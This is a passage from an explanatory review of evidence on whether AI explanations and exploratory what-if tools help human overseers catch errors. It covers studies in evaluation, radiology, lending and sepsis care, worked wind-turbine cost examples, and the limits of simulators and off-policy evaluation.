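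Experienced people can be swayed when the task has no clear answer. Researchers from Harvard Business School, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to screen proposals for a social-impact competition run by MIT Solve. Some evaluators had no AI help, some saw a language model's pass-or-reject recommendation, and some saw the same recommendation with a written explanation. An "error" here means a disagreement with the panel of four experts used as the benchmark.

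*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026), which quotes the researchers' paper, reports that recommendations improved decisions when given without explanations but not when given with them. Explanations made evaluators especially willing to follow advice to reject. False negatives, proposals that the evaluators rejected but the panel would have advanced, therefore increased substantially. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* adds that false positives, weak proposals that got through, fell. Neither account gives the two error rates, so the size of the tradeoff is unclear, but a shift in the criterion would produce this pattern.

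Lane, Boussioux and colleagues reported a slightly different result in an earlier abstract, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They wrote that evaluators with either kind of AI advice did better than those without any, so in that version explanations did not cancel the benefit of the advice. In both versions, explanations led people to follow the advice more without improving their decisions, so that is the safer conclusion.

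Less persuasive explanations might do less harm, but there is no sign that they would help people catch errors. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied how persuasive the explanations were. No version made a meaningful difference to accuracy compared with showing the prediction alone. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made them worse at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones.

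Some overseers prefer not to read explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could ask why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed that race or gender played a part. Participants skipped the explanation most often when their bonus depended on the loans being repaid. Explanations are therefore unlikely to help overseers notice that an AI system has the wrong goal when they are paid to pursue the same goal.

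### The favourable evidence

The best result for explanations among professionals comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Each case included a short description and one or more scans. One group worked alone. The others received a diagnosis from GPT-4, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

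Radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. The confidence interval for the 7.2-point advantage runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be tiny or large. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors.

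The study's figures don't strongly support the idea that step-by-step reasoning helps radiologists catch wrong advice. Radiologists shown the reasoning followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4 per cent of the time, compared with 25 to 31 per cent for those shown the plain diagnosis, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct. The reasoning seems to have helped by getting people to accept more correct diagnoses. This matters because rejecting good advice can also harm a patient, but it doesn't show that radiologists caught more errors.

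The groups also received advice of different quality. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it did not, which could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether the AI system was right. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, they no longer found a significant effect, though a real one would be harder to detect with fewer cases.

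Radiologists did worst on wrong advice when it came as a list of five diagnoses, choosing the list's incorrect top answer 63 to 80 per cent of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes people less likely to think of others. This matters for exploratory tools too, because just showing alternatives did not lead these radiologists to weigh them.

Explanations may help people learn more than they help with the current decision. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, predicted what a person would probably choose and explained why the AI system chose differently. Most explanations justify the AI system's choice without considering what the user was thinking. In an experiment with 628 participants, people who received contrastive explanations became better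 at making decisions on their own than those who received the usual kind, and were no less accurate while using the AI system. Better judgement about the task should help an overseer catch errors later, but the experiment did not measure whether people also learned where the AI system fails.

Explanations might also help with fairness. In the parole study by Daish and colleagues, 48 people with no legal training read profiles of prisoners and decided whether to grant parole. They decided alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI system's ethnic bias. The same criminal histories appeared equally often for each sex and ethnic group, so the researchers could attribute any difference in decisions between groups to the participants. Participants showed significantly less sex and ethnic bias when they had the recommendation and chart than when they decided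 alone.

Most of that improvement may have come from the recommendations, which the researchers had balanced in advance. Compared with recommendations alone, the charts made decisions only marginally fairer, though they also improved performance on the task. But a random number generator had produced the bias figures, half of them high and half low, so the charts probably gave participants no information about whether a given recommendation was right. If the charts helped, it was presumably by reminding participants to think about bias. Such a reminder is easy to add and may be worth having, but it would not show an overseer which recommendations are unfair.

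### When checking is cheaper than solving

To explain why some explanations help and most do not, Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps when it lets a person verify the answer with less effort than working it out from scratch. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested a version of this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*.

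Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system. A marked route is an ideal explanation for this task, because following a line is much easier than finding the way, and a wrong route eventually hits a wall. In hard mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer. Over-reliance also depended on how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake, so people seemed to check the answer when they had enough reason to make the effort.

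In the wind turbine example, repair costs 4 units and failure costs 20. Suppose that in one case in ten, the advice to keep running rests on a bad estimate and the true probability of failure is 0.4. Running the turbine then costs 0.4 × 20 = 8 units on average, 4 more than the repair. An operator who always accepts this advice loses an average of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 units per recommendation. A full inspection at 1 unit per recommendation would therefore cost more than it saves, even if it caught every error.

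Now suppose the explanation gives the vibration sensor as the main reason for the advice, and testing that sensor takes 0.1 units. If the test reveals half of the errors, it saves 0.2 units and is worth doing, but if it reveals one error in ten, it saves only 0.04 and a sensible operator will skip it. So a check must use fewer units than solving the task, and it must also catch enough errors to save at least as many units as it uses.

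This accounts for several of the results. No quick check can establish whether a social venture will succeed, so the evaluators at MIT Solve could only judge whether the explanation sounded right. Lay people could confirm that a mole was lopsided, but that did little to help them tell moles from melanomas. The system retrieved only similar photographs that had the same diagnosis as its own answer, so comparing them was likely to favour that answer whether or not it was correct. In the sepsis simulation, doctors could quickly check an extreme dose against their own, so the explanations added little.

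The radiology result fits this account less well. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as colleagues who didn't, even though such reasoning should be close to ideal for verification when radiologists can see the scan and have the training to use it. Perhaps the reasoning didn't make mistakes easier to see, since GPT-4 never paired a wrong diagnosis with a correct explanation, and refuting a coherent argument for the wrong disease may take as long as diagnosing the case.

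The nursing experiment is even harder to reconcile with the account. The notes were already on the screen, next to a prediction they did not support, so checking should have taken a few seconds, but participants mostly went with the prediction. Inexperienced students may not have known what the notes implied, which would have made checking difficult for them. Or they may have settled on an answer when they saw the red bar, before weighing anything. In that case the problem lies in attention and anchoring, which an account based on the effort of checking leaves out.

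The account can also become circular if researchers wait until they see that an explanation worked before deciding it was easy to verify. To test the account fairly, researchers would first measure how long the check takes and how many errors it reveals to people with the overseer's training, then predict which explanations will reduce over-reliance. The maze studies come close, because the researchers set the difficulty of both the task and the explanation. The studies of doctors and nurses did not measure the difficulty of checking in this way, so for professional work the account is still only a plausible interpretation of the results.

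## How does a tool let an overseer change the policy, the dynamics or the reward?

Checking the reasons behind a piece of advice can take as much work as deciding afresh. An exploratory tool moves some of that work to a computer. The overseer makes one change, a probe, and the tool recalculates the value of a policy, which is the total reward the policy should earn on average:

V = E[Σ γ^t r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and Σ sums over the steps. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the average over all the ways events could unfold. A computer usually estimates V by simulating many rollouts of the policy and averaging their total discounted rewards.

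Changing the policy changes the actions in the rollouts. Changing the dynamics changes how likely each course of events is, and therefore the average that E takes. Changing the reward changes the numbers r_t but not the events, as long as the policy stays the same.

### Probing the gearbox

In the wind turbine example, a repair costs 4 units, a failure costs 20, and the system estimates the probability of failure within the month at 0.1. There is only one step, so γ has no effect, and V is −2 for keeping the turbine running and −4 for repairing it. Every reward here is a cost, so it is simpler to drop the minus signs and look for the lowest expected cost.

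Suppose the operator suspects a loose vibration sensor. They can probe the dynamics by entering a different failure probability, p, and the tool then shows the new expected cost of each action. As before, the advice changes once p exceeds 0.2, which is twice the system's estimate. The operator only needs to judge whether the true probability could plausibly be that high. A feature-importance chart would also have worked fairly well here, since it would have pointed to vibration without any probing.

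If the operator worries that a failing gearbox could injure a technician, they can probe the reward by entering a higher cost of failure. Keeping the gearbox running then costs 0.1 times the new figure, so the recommendation changes once a failure costs more than 40. The system's figure is 20, so the operator has to judge whether the omitted harm adds more than 20 units to the average failure, which is easier than putting an exact figure on the harm. An explanation would probably have missed this omission, because its chart would have listed vibration and oil temperature, which differ between gearboxes, and left out the cost of a failure, which is the same for all of them.

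A probe of the policy can expose a missing option. The operator proposes inspecting the gearbox first, at a cost of 1 unit, and repairing it only if the inspection finds a coming failure. Suppose inspections catch 80 per cent of coming failures. The expected cost has three parts:

- the inspection: 1
- failures caught and repaired: 0.1 × 0.8 × 4 = 0.32
- failures missed: 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.40

The total is 1.72, which is better than the 2 units for running on. A contrastive explanation would have shown the operator why running on was better than repairing, but it would have left out inspection because the system never evaluated that option.

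However, the result depends on the inspection price and catch rate, both of which the operator had to supply. Inspection is better than continuing to run the gearbox only if it catches more than 62.5 per cent of coming failures. The calculation also assumes that inspectors never condemn a healthy gearbox. If they condemned one healthy gearbox in ten, needless repairs would add 0.9 × 0.1 × 4 = 0.36 and bring the total to 2.08, slightly worse than the original advice.

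The result of one probe can depend on another. With inspection available, running on is cheapest only when p is below about 0.08, inspection is cheapest from there to about 0.42, and immediate repair is cheapest above that. The threshold of 0.2 was correct only for a choice between running on and immediate repair. An operator who probed only the dynamics would find that threshold but miss the range where inspection is cheapest.

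The length of the simulation can matter more than any of this. Suppose every gearbox that survives the month needs the 4-unit repair the month after, and γ is close to 1. Running on then costs 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6, inspecting costs 5.32, and repairing now still costs 4. Repairing now is clearly the cheapest option, which the one-month sum missed because it left out the cost of postponed repairs.

### Re-scoring and re-optimising

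After a change to the dynamics or the reward, a tool can either re-score the same policy or re-optimise, which means searching for a new best one. If the operator raises the failure probability to 0.3, re-scoring shows that the old advice, to run on, would have an expected cost of 6 if that figure were right. Re-optimising shows that the system would advise repair if it used the operator's figure, at an expected cost of 4. Sticking with the old advice would then add 2 units to the expected cost.

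Either result can mislead by itself. At a failure probability of 0.19, the cost of running on nearly doubles, from 2 to 3.8, but running on is still better than repairing. At 0.21 the advice changes to repairing, although the two actions' costs differ by only 0.2 units.

Re-optimising also takes much more computation, since the tool may have to try many policies and simulate rollouts of each. Probing the policy avoids this search because the overseer supplies the alternative.

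### Re-running a decision model

*Interactive visualization for testing Markov Decision Processes* (McGregor, Buckingham and colleagues, 2017) describes MDPvis, a tool that lets an overseer change the policy, the dynamics and the reward. MDPvis connects to software that simulates a Markov decision process, which is a formal model of a decision problem made up of the possible situations, the actions, the dynamics and the reward.

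When MDPvis starts, it requests a list of adjustable numbers from the simulator and shows them in three panels, for the reward, the model and the policy. The model panel covers the dynamics, along with settings such as how many steps to simulate. After editing a number, the user can press one button to run new rollouts with the current policy (re-scoring) or another to compute a new policy (re-optimising).

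The results appear as histograms of the situation at a chosen moment and as fan charts, which show the range of paths a quantity could take over time. For forest models, the user can also open maps of individual simulated landscapes. A history panel keeps earlier runs, and a comparison mode shows the difference between any two.

Users can therefore change every part of the model, but only through numbers that its developers chose to expose. A wind-farm operator could raise the cost of a failure but could not add an inspection unless a developer had written one into the simulator. Editing a neural-network policy is also impractical because people cannot interpret its weights.

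McGregor and colleagues built MDPvis for testing and debugging. They intended it for software developers, optimisation researchers and specialists willing to learn the formal model, rather than overseers with a queue of cases to approve. Their main example is a simulator of wildfires in American forests, where the policy decides whether to fight each fire or let it burn. According to the MDPvis website, a fire may destroy timber, but letting it burn clears fuel from the land and saves the cost of fighting it.

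Forestry economists on the team compared two extreme policies, fighting every fire and fighting none, and were surprised that fighting none earned more. They narrowed the display to the rollouts with the largest fires and found that the harvest limit explained the result. The limit depends on how fast trees grow, and they grow very fast after a large fire. This looked like a possible error in the model, but after trying other federal simulators, the team concluded that it reflected real trade-offs.

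The same display of large fires showed that fires never spread east or south, which was definitely a bug. Users also found it easy to improve on the computed "best" policy by adjusting it by hand, so the optimiser was not working properly. These are impressive finds for a first session, but McGregor and colleagues call the evidence anecdotal. The users were co-authors, and the student who built the tool worked alongside them.

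The detailed simulator was also too slow for interactive use, since one 100-year rollout could take up to seven hours. In *Fast Optimization of Wildfire Suppression Policies with SMAC*, McGregor, Houtman and colleagues (2017) replaced the simulator during the search with a fast approximation that builds new rollouts from short pieces of old ones. A companion paper, *Factoring Exogenous State for Model-Free Monte Carlo* (2017), describes this approximation.

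They then changed the reward to represent four sets of interests and computed a policy for each. The "home owner" reward counted only smoke and recreation, and the best policy found for it was to fight about 80 per cent of fires. The "timber" reward led to a policy of letting most fires burn, because this increased harvests. The "politics" reward, which left out the cost of firefighting, led to nearly the same policy for ecological reasons.

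Timber companies and politicians might therefore agree on a policy while disagreeing about its purpose. Re-scoring a single policy under the four rewards would not have revealed this. When McGregor and colleagues tested the four policies in the detailed simulator, they found that the fast approximation had overstated the value of each, though not drastically.

### Asking for a policy in words

An overseer who wants to try something the developers did not foresee needs a way to add it. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses language models for this. It works with an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means the agent learned its policy by trial and error from rewards. In the paper's example, the agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks, to keep the two lower tanks at set levels.

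Suppose the user asks why the plant doesn't use a simple on-off controller, which switches each pump between two settings. The system proceeds as follows:

1. A language model called the coordinator identifies the type of request and selects a tool for it.
2. Another, the coder, writes the on-off controller as a computer program.
3. The system runs the program. If it crashes, a debugger model analyses the error and sends the coder instructions for a new attempt.
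4. An evaluator model checks whether the program does what the user asked for. If it doesn't, the coder tries again, up to a set limit.
5. The simulator runs the new policy for a chosen period, then returns control to the original agent.
6. The user sees how the pumps, the water levels and the reward would have differed, with a written commentary.

Users can also fix an action for a while, for example by holding one pump at 2.5 volts, or describe a style of behaviour. If a user asks for "more conservative" behaviour, the system moves each setting only a fraction of the way towards the agent's choice. If the pump is at 2 volts, the agent chooses 4 and the fraction is 0.3, the pump goes to 2 + 0.3 × (4 − 2) = 2.6 volts.

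A probe can show that a policy is sound even though it looks wrong. In one example, the water in one tank briefly moved the wrong way after a change of target. Requesting the opposite behaviour fixed this but worsened both the same problem in the other tank and overall control. The agent had been accepting a small fault in one tank to avoid a larger one in the other.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the system interpreted requests correctly, but not whether it helped anyone. The best version correctly identified the type of request in 97.5 per cent of attempts on 90 test questions. Writing new policies was harder, but the debugger greatly reduced the number of failures on ten such requests, which the researchers repeated seven times.

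The failures that matter most for oversight are those the evaluator misses. If a coder model implemented "inspect first" as an inspection that catches every coming failure, the gearbox calculation would give 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.40 instead of 1.72. That result looks plausible, and an operator who can't read the program would have no easy way to notice the mistake.

TalkToAgent covers only part of what MDPvis does. Users can change actions and policies, but not the dynamics or the reward. The system breaks the reward into parts, but Kim and colleagues leave for future work the question of what the agent would do if it pursued just one of them.

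### Looking inside the reward

Breaking the reward into parts, or reward decomposition, starts from the value of a single action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual definition: Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in situation s and following the policy afterwards. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out, a single Q figure hides the considerations for and against an action. If the reward is a sum of named parts, however, Q is too:

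Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

where c runs over the parts. A tool can then draw a bar for each part of each action, and subtracting one action's bars from another's shows what drove the choice.

*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains why an agent playing the video game Gopher moved left without firing when it could have done both. The part of the reward linked to the gopher favoured moving without firing by 0.396, and the part linked to the ground favoured doing both by 0.047, so moving without firing had a net advantage of 0.349.

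Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested reward bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game, then described how it made decisions. Each participant saw reward bars, maps of what had influenced the agent, both or neither. Only the group with both did significantly better than the group with neither.

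The agent had a fault that the researchers called paranoia. It expected heavy penalties for harming its own side even when it was attacking an enemy. All eight participants who pointed this out had seen the reward bars, which is good evidence that the bars can expose a fault that is otherwise hard to see. But about half of the participants had seen the bars, and roughly seven in eight of them did not mention the fault.

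Reward bars are explanations, since they describe the agent's own calculation, but they also make it easy to test a different weighting of the reward. In the gearbox example, continuing to run has a failure bar of −2 and repairing has a repair bar of −4. An operator who thinks failures are three times as bad as the agent assumes can triple the first bar to −6 and see that repairing now scores higher. This only re-scores the two options, because the bars still assume that the agent will follow its old policy afterwards. The operator also can't reweight anything the designers left out of the reward, so if they forgot about injuries, there is no injury bar to enlarge.

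The problem is worse when developers train a neural network to infer the reward from people's behaviour or preferences, as they often do, because nobody can simply look up what reward the network assigns to a gearbox failure. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) proposes examining the network through its outputs. An algorithm takes part of a rollout, generates another path from the same starting point, and shows the average reward of each. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and 2 for swerving, the user can guess that the reward penalises swerving.

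Wehner and colleagues ran their test in a simulated burning building from which an agent had to rescue people. In place of human users, they trained a second neural network on 800 such pairs and had it predict the reward for new paths. The correlation between its predictions and the actual rewards reached 0.60 at most, so the network had learned something about the reward but missed a good deal. They say this doesn't show whether people would learn anything.

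The algorithm's way of selecting examples is a drawback for an overseer looking for a value that the reward omits, because it favours, among other things, pairs of paths whose rewards differ widely. Suppose a learned reward gives −20 both to a failure that injures a technician and to one that injures nobody. The algorithm would tend to pass over this pair, the most revealing one, because the rewards are equal. An operator who could choose both paths would find the pair in one attempt, provided they thought of injuries and the simulator recorded them.

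### Where contrastive explanation ends

Some software that produces counterfactual explanations is described as a way to explore. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) present EARL, a library that "enables users to explore 'what-if' scenarios". They apply it to a simulated bike-sharing scheme in which an agent moves bikes between five stations. EARL takes one of the agent's decisions and searches for a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently. Some of its methods look for a change in the recent past that would have led to another decision, and others look for a change in the future.

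The bike-sharing test produced a contrastive explanation, for two reasons. The researchers did not specify which other decision they wanted, so the software chose both the new situation and the new action. The result also showed where the agent's choice would change, rather than whether another choice would serve cyclists better.

A tool supports exploration when the overseer supplies an alternative and the tool works out its consequences. A single system can offer both explanation and exploration. TalkToAgent explains when it ranks the inputs that influenced a pump setting, and lets the user explore when it simulates the on-off controller they asked for. The wording of a request is a poor guide to which one the user will get. For example, "why don't we use an on-off controller?" sounds like a request for an explanation, but the system responds with a simulation.

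What matters for oversight is whether the overseer can change something the system treated as fixed, such as the penalty for a failure or the list of options. The label "post hoc" doesn't indicate this either. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses it for any explanation produced after the agent has finished training, as does Saulières. By that definition, a what-if simulation of a trained agent could count as post hoc too.

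### Many probes at once

Policy analysts, who advise governments on matters such as water supply and climate, have long worked with models they can't fully trust. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making*, traces their approach to an argument at RAND, an American research organisation, in 1982, when British ships were on their way to the Falkland Islands. Sceptics challenged colleagues who built combat simulations, asking them to predict the war. The model-builders declined, saying their models were for insight. The sceptics wondered what that insight could be worth if nobody trusted the models' predictions.

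*Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (Bankes, 1993) distinguishes two uses of models. Analysts can consolidate what they know into one model and use it to predict, or they can run computational experiments to see what would follow from many different assumptions, without treating any one set as correct. The second use is exploratory modelling.

A later RAND book organises such work under the acronym XLRM. X stands for uncertainties outside the decision-maker's control, L for policy levers, R for the relationships that connect actions to outcomes, and M for the measures of success. In the terms used for AI systems, the levers make up the policy, the uncertainties and relationships make up the dynamics, and the measures correspond to the reward. Varying the relationships goes further than the other probes of the dynamics because the analyst replaces the equations as well as the numbers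 in them. This gives some protection against errors in the underlying model that a tool built on a single simulator doesn't provide.

Robust decision making, the method Lempert describes, begins with a proposed plan and runs the model many times to find the conditions under which the plan fails. Analysts then look for a plan that does acceptably well across most of those conditions, even if it is not the best in any of them. A small version for the gearbox, using the one-month costs, needs only three failure probabilities:

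| Failure probability | Run on | Repair | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.36 |
| 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 1.72 |
| 0.30 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 3.16 |

Running on can cost up to 2.84 units more than the best option in the same row, repairing up to 3 more, and inspecting up to 0.36 more. An operator who distrusts the estimate of 0.1 could therefore choose to inspect without settling on a better estimate.

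Real analyses are far larger. In a water-planning study that Lempert (2016) presented, analysts tested strategies against 24,000 possible futures and scored them on 26 measures, from energy supply to recreation. A computer then searched the results for the combinations of conditions in which each strategy did badly.

A systematic search of this kind would help because an overseer using an exploratory tool otherwise has to suspect something before probing it. A tool could vary every assumption in advance and flag the ones on which a recommendation depends. For the gearbox, it would report that the advice fails if the failure probability is more than twice the estimate, even to an operator who had never thought about the sensor. Someone would still have to choose the ranges and list the options, and a search over failure probabilities would not have found the inspection.

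Teams of analysts usually carry out such studies, while an overseer may have only seconds for each case. The search would probably have to happen beforehand, perhaps as part of the systemic oversight that looks at many cases together. Even where there is time for the method, it is unclear how much it improves decisions, and Lempert lists more extensive evaluation of its effectiveness as future work.

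## When do a tool's what-if answers mislead?

A tool that tests many assumptions at once still gets its figures from a model or from past records. If these are wrong, the answers will be wrong too, however many questions the overseer asks. Even good data can mislead someone who looks through enough of it, because a striking pattern will eventually appear by chance.

### One model behind both answers

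Suppose the wind turbine system learned its failure probability of 0.1 from a calmer site, and the true probability here is 0.3. A tool built on the same model would estimate the expected cost of keeping the turbine running at 2 units, against 4 for repairing it. The true expected cost of keeping it running is 6, so the system's advice not to repair is wrong, and the tool's what-if answers contain the same error.

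More what-if questions won't necessarily reveal the error. If the operator raises the cost of a failure from 20 to 35, the tool still shows running on as cheaper than repairing, at 3.5 against 4, although the true expected cost is 10.5. The operator might reasonably conclude that the advice is robust, but both answers rest on the same failure probability of 0.1, so the second adds no independent evidence for the first. A flight planner that treats a weather forecast as fact has the same flaw, as does a display that marks an area as safe because of a sensor error.

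Some probes are still useful when the model is faulty. Inspecting the gearbox first, for example, is the cheapest of the three options at either probability. An operator who distrusts the estimate can also type in a different one. The most worrying errors are in parts of the model that the operator has no reason to question or no way to change.

### Small errors over many steps

Over longer periods, errors can accumulate, because a simulator feeds its own predictions back in. A wrong prediction for March becomes the starting point for April. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, limits how far this can go. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, then for any policy

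|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here V is the policy's true value and V̂ is its value according to the model. ε_R is the largest error in the expected one-step reward, and ε_T is the largest error in the next-step probabilities, measured as the sum of absolute differences over all possible next situations. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the effect of transition errors grows with the square of this horizon, while the effect of reward errors grows only linearly. The square arises because the model can make an error at every step, and each error can affect all later steps.

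The lemma overstates the danger for long horizons. It lets a fresh share of the probability go astray at each step, even after all of it has already gone astray. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, corrected this by tracking how much of the predicted distribution can still be right. Their limit is

1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

If the rewards are correct but the model puts one percentage point of probability on the wrong outcome at each step, ε_T is 0.02, because one outcome gets 0.01 too much probability and another gets 0.01 too little.

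| γ | Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Limit from the lemma | Lobel and Parr's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The lemma's last figure is useless, since no error can exceed 1,000. The corrected limits are still large, and a very simple case reaches them. In this case, a turbine earns 1 unit a month while it works. In the model it never breaks, but in reality it has a 1 per cent chance each month of breaking for good. With γ at 0.99, the turbine's value is 100 in the model, but its true value is about 50.

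These are worst cases, and an overseer mostly needs to know which option is better, not each option's exact value. If the model overvalues every option by the same amount, the ranking is still correct, but errors that differ between options can change it. Lobel and Parr note that someone who follows the model's best policy can lose up to twice the limit compared with the policy that is actually best.

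Luo and colleagues give another version of the lemma that matters more for exploration. It combines the model's error on the kind of data it was trained on with a term for how far the tested policy departs from the one that produced the data. A model can therefore be accurate about familiar choices but poor on unusual ones, which are often the reason people open an exploratory tool.

One remedy is to keep rollouts short, and Luo and colleagues mention researchers who stop before ten steps. But short rollouts can miss later consequences, as when the one-month gearbox sum left out the next month's repair bill. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, a 2026 paper, argues that better guarantees will have to come from how developers train the simulator, because sharper analysis of the error can improve them little further.

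### Estimating an untried policy from past records

A tool can also skip the simulator and estimate from past records how a new policy would have done. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation. The usual starting point is importance sampling, which gives more weight to records that resemble what the new policy would have produced. For one record,

w = Π π_new(a_t | s_t) / π_old(a_t | s_t)

The fraction compares how likely the new and old policies are to choose action a_t in situation s_t, and Π multiplies the fractions for all the steps. The estimated value of the new policy is the average, across all records, of w times the record's total reward.

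Suppose a new policy matches past choices half the time at each of ten steps. The share of records that follow it throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. If the new policy always picks a single action at each step, all the remaining records get a weight of zero. Out of 5,000 records, about five would count, and one extra failure among those five would raise the estimated failure rate by 20 percentage points.

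Real medical data can be this thin. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) learned a treatment policy from the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Of the 3,855 patients set aside for testing, only 25 on average had received the treatment it recommended throughout. Those patients stayed for about 15 hours, compared with an average of 52. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched only 167 patients.

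When so few records match a policy, a terrible policy can look excellent. One estimator ranked "never treat" above every other policy that Gottesman and colleagues tried, because the only matching records came from patients well enough to need no treatment. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) describes the same problem for a policy of withholding treatment from critical patients. Doctors almost never do this, so the deaths among those patients would get almost no weight in the estimate.

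A simpler check also failed. It compared patients' death rates by how close their doctors' doses were to the learned policy's. Patients died less often when the doses were close, but Gottesman and colleagues found much the same pattern when they replaced the policy's doses with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so almost any policy that mostly recommends small doses will pass this check.

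### When the records leave something out

Severity of illness is a confounder because it affects both the choice of action and the outcome. Analysts can adjust for it if the records include it, but otherwise it is a hidden confounder. No statistical test of the records can prove that there are no hidden confounders.

Suppose 100 gearboxes have identical sensor readings. Fifty are quiet, with a 0.05 probability of failing within the month, and fifty are grinding, with a probability of 0.35. Technicians hear the grinding and repair those gearboxes, but nobody records the noise. In the records, about one in twenty gearboxes left running fails. If a failure costs 20 units, the tool therefore estimates the cost of running on at 0.05 × 20 = 1 unit. For a grinding gearbox the true figure is 0.35 × 20 = 7 units, which is more than the 4 units a repair costs. With more records of the same kind, the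 tool would give the same wrong answer more precisely. An operator who hears the grinding has information missing from the tool's data, and should give it more weight than the tool's estimate.

A tool's what-if answers can also depend on how analysts summarise the records. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups by their current measurements and learned a treatment policy for the groups. When they repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the new policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices. An overseer who saw only one of these policies would not know that the others existed.

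Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from such estimates. From past records, Yu and Huang (2023) report in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that their learned policy could reduce deaths by a large margin. The 2021 cardiovascular paper left out statistical off-policy evaluation, citing research that found it unreliable for sepsis. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the developers of the AI Clinician, an earlier sepsis system, defended their method against critics but agreed that the problem is very difficult.

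*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis system in which a language model proposes doses that clinicians might give and a second model picks the one with the best predicted outcome. On a scale where death scores −1 and survival +1, before discounting, the system's estimated advantage over clinicians is 0.214, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. But the effective sample size, roughly the number of patients who contribute to the weighted part of the estimate, was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried about two thirds of the total weight. The interval also treats the fitted models as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from training them. An overseer who saw only the estimate and its interval would probably trust the result too much.

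### Checking the model

A second model can help if it fails in different places from the first. In the sepsis study by Gottesman and colleagues, a model fitted to the records estimated the learned policy's value at about 70. On their scale, a policy that saved every patient would score only about 50 unless it also shortened hospital stays greatly. Importance sampling gave noisier but more realistic figures, so comparing the two would have exposed the overestimate. However, one of the weighted estimators used the fitted model's predictions to reduce noise, which made its results somewhat too optimistic as well.

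Pei and colleagues also compare two methods, one that reweights past records and one that predicts outcomes directly. They treat agreement between the two as stronger evidence than either result alone. This is sensible, but the reweighting method uses the direct method's predictions, so an error in those predictions can affect both. The two methods can also disagree widely. For one comparison policy, reweighting gave a value of 1.136, above the maximum possible score of 1, while direct prediction gave 0.617.

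Combining models can improve predictions. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*, built patient simulators for HIV and sepsis out of two parts. One part predicts from similar past patients, which works well for common conditions but badly for rare ones. The other is a simpler model of the disease that handles unfamiliar cases better. A neural network sets the weight given to each, and the mixture predicted patients' progress better than either part alone. For oversight, though, it would be better to show both predictions when they differ widely, because the disagreement is a useful warning that a single blended answer hides.

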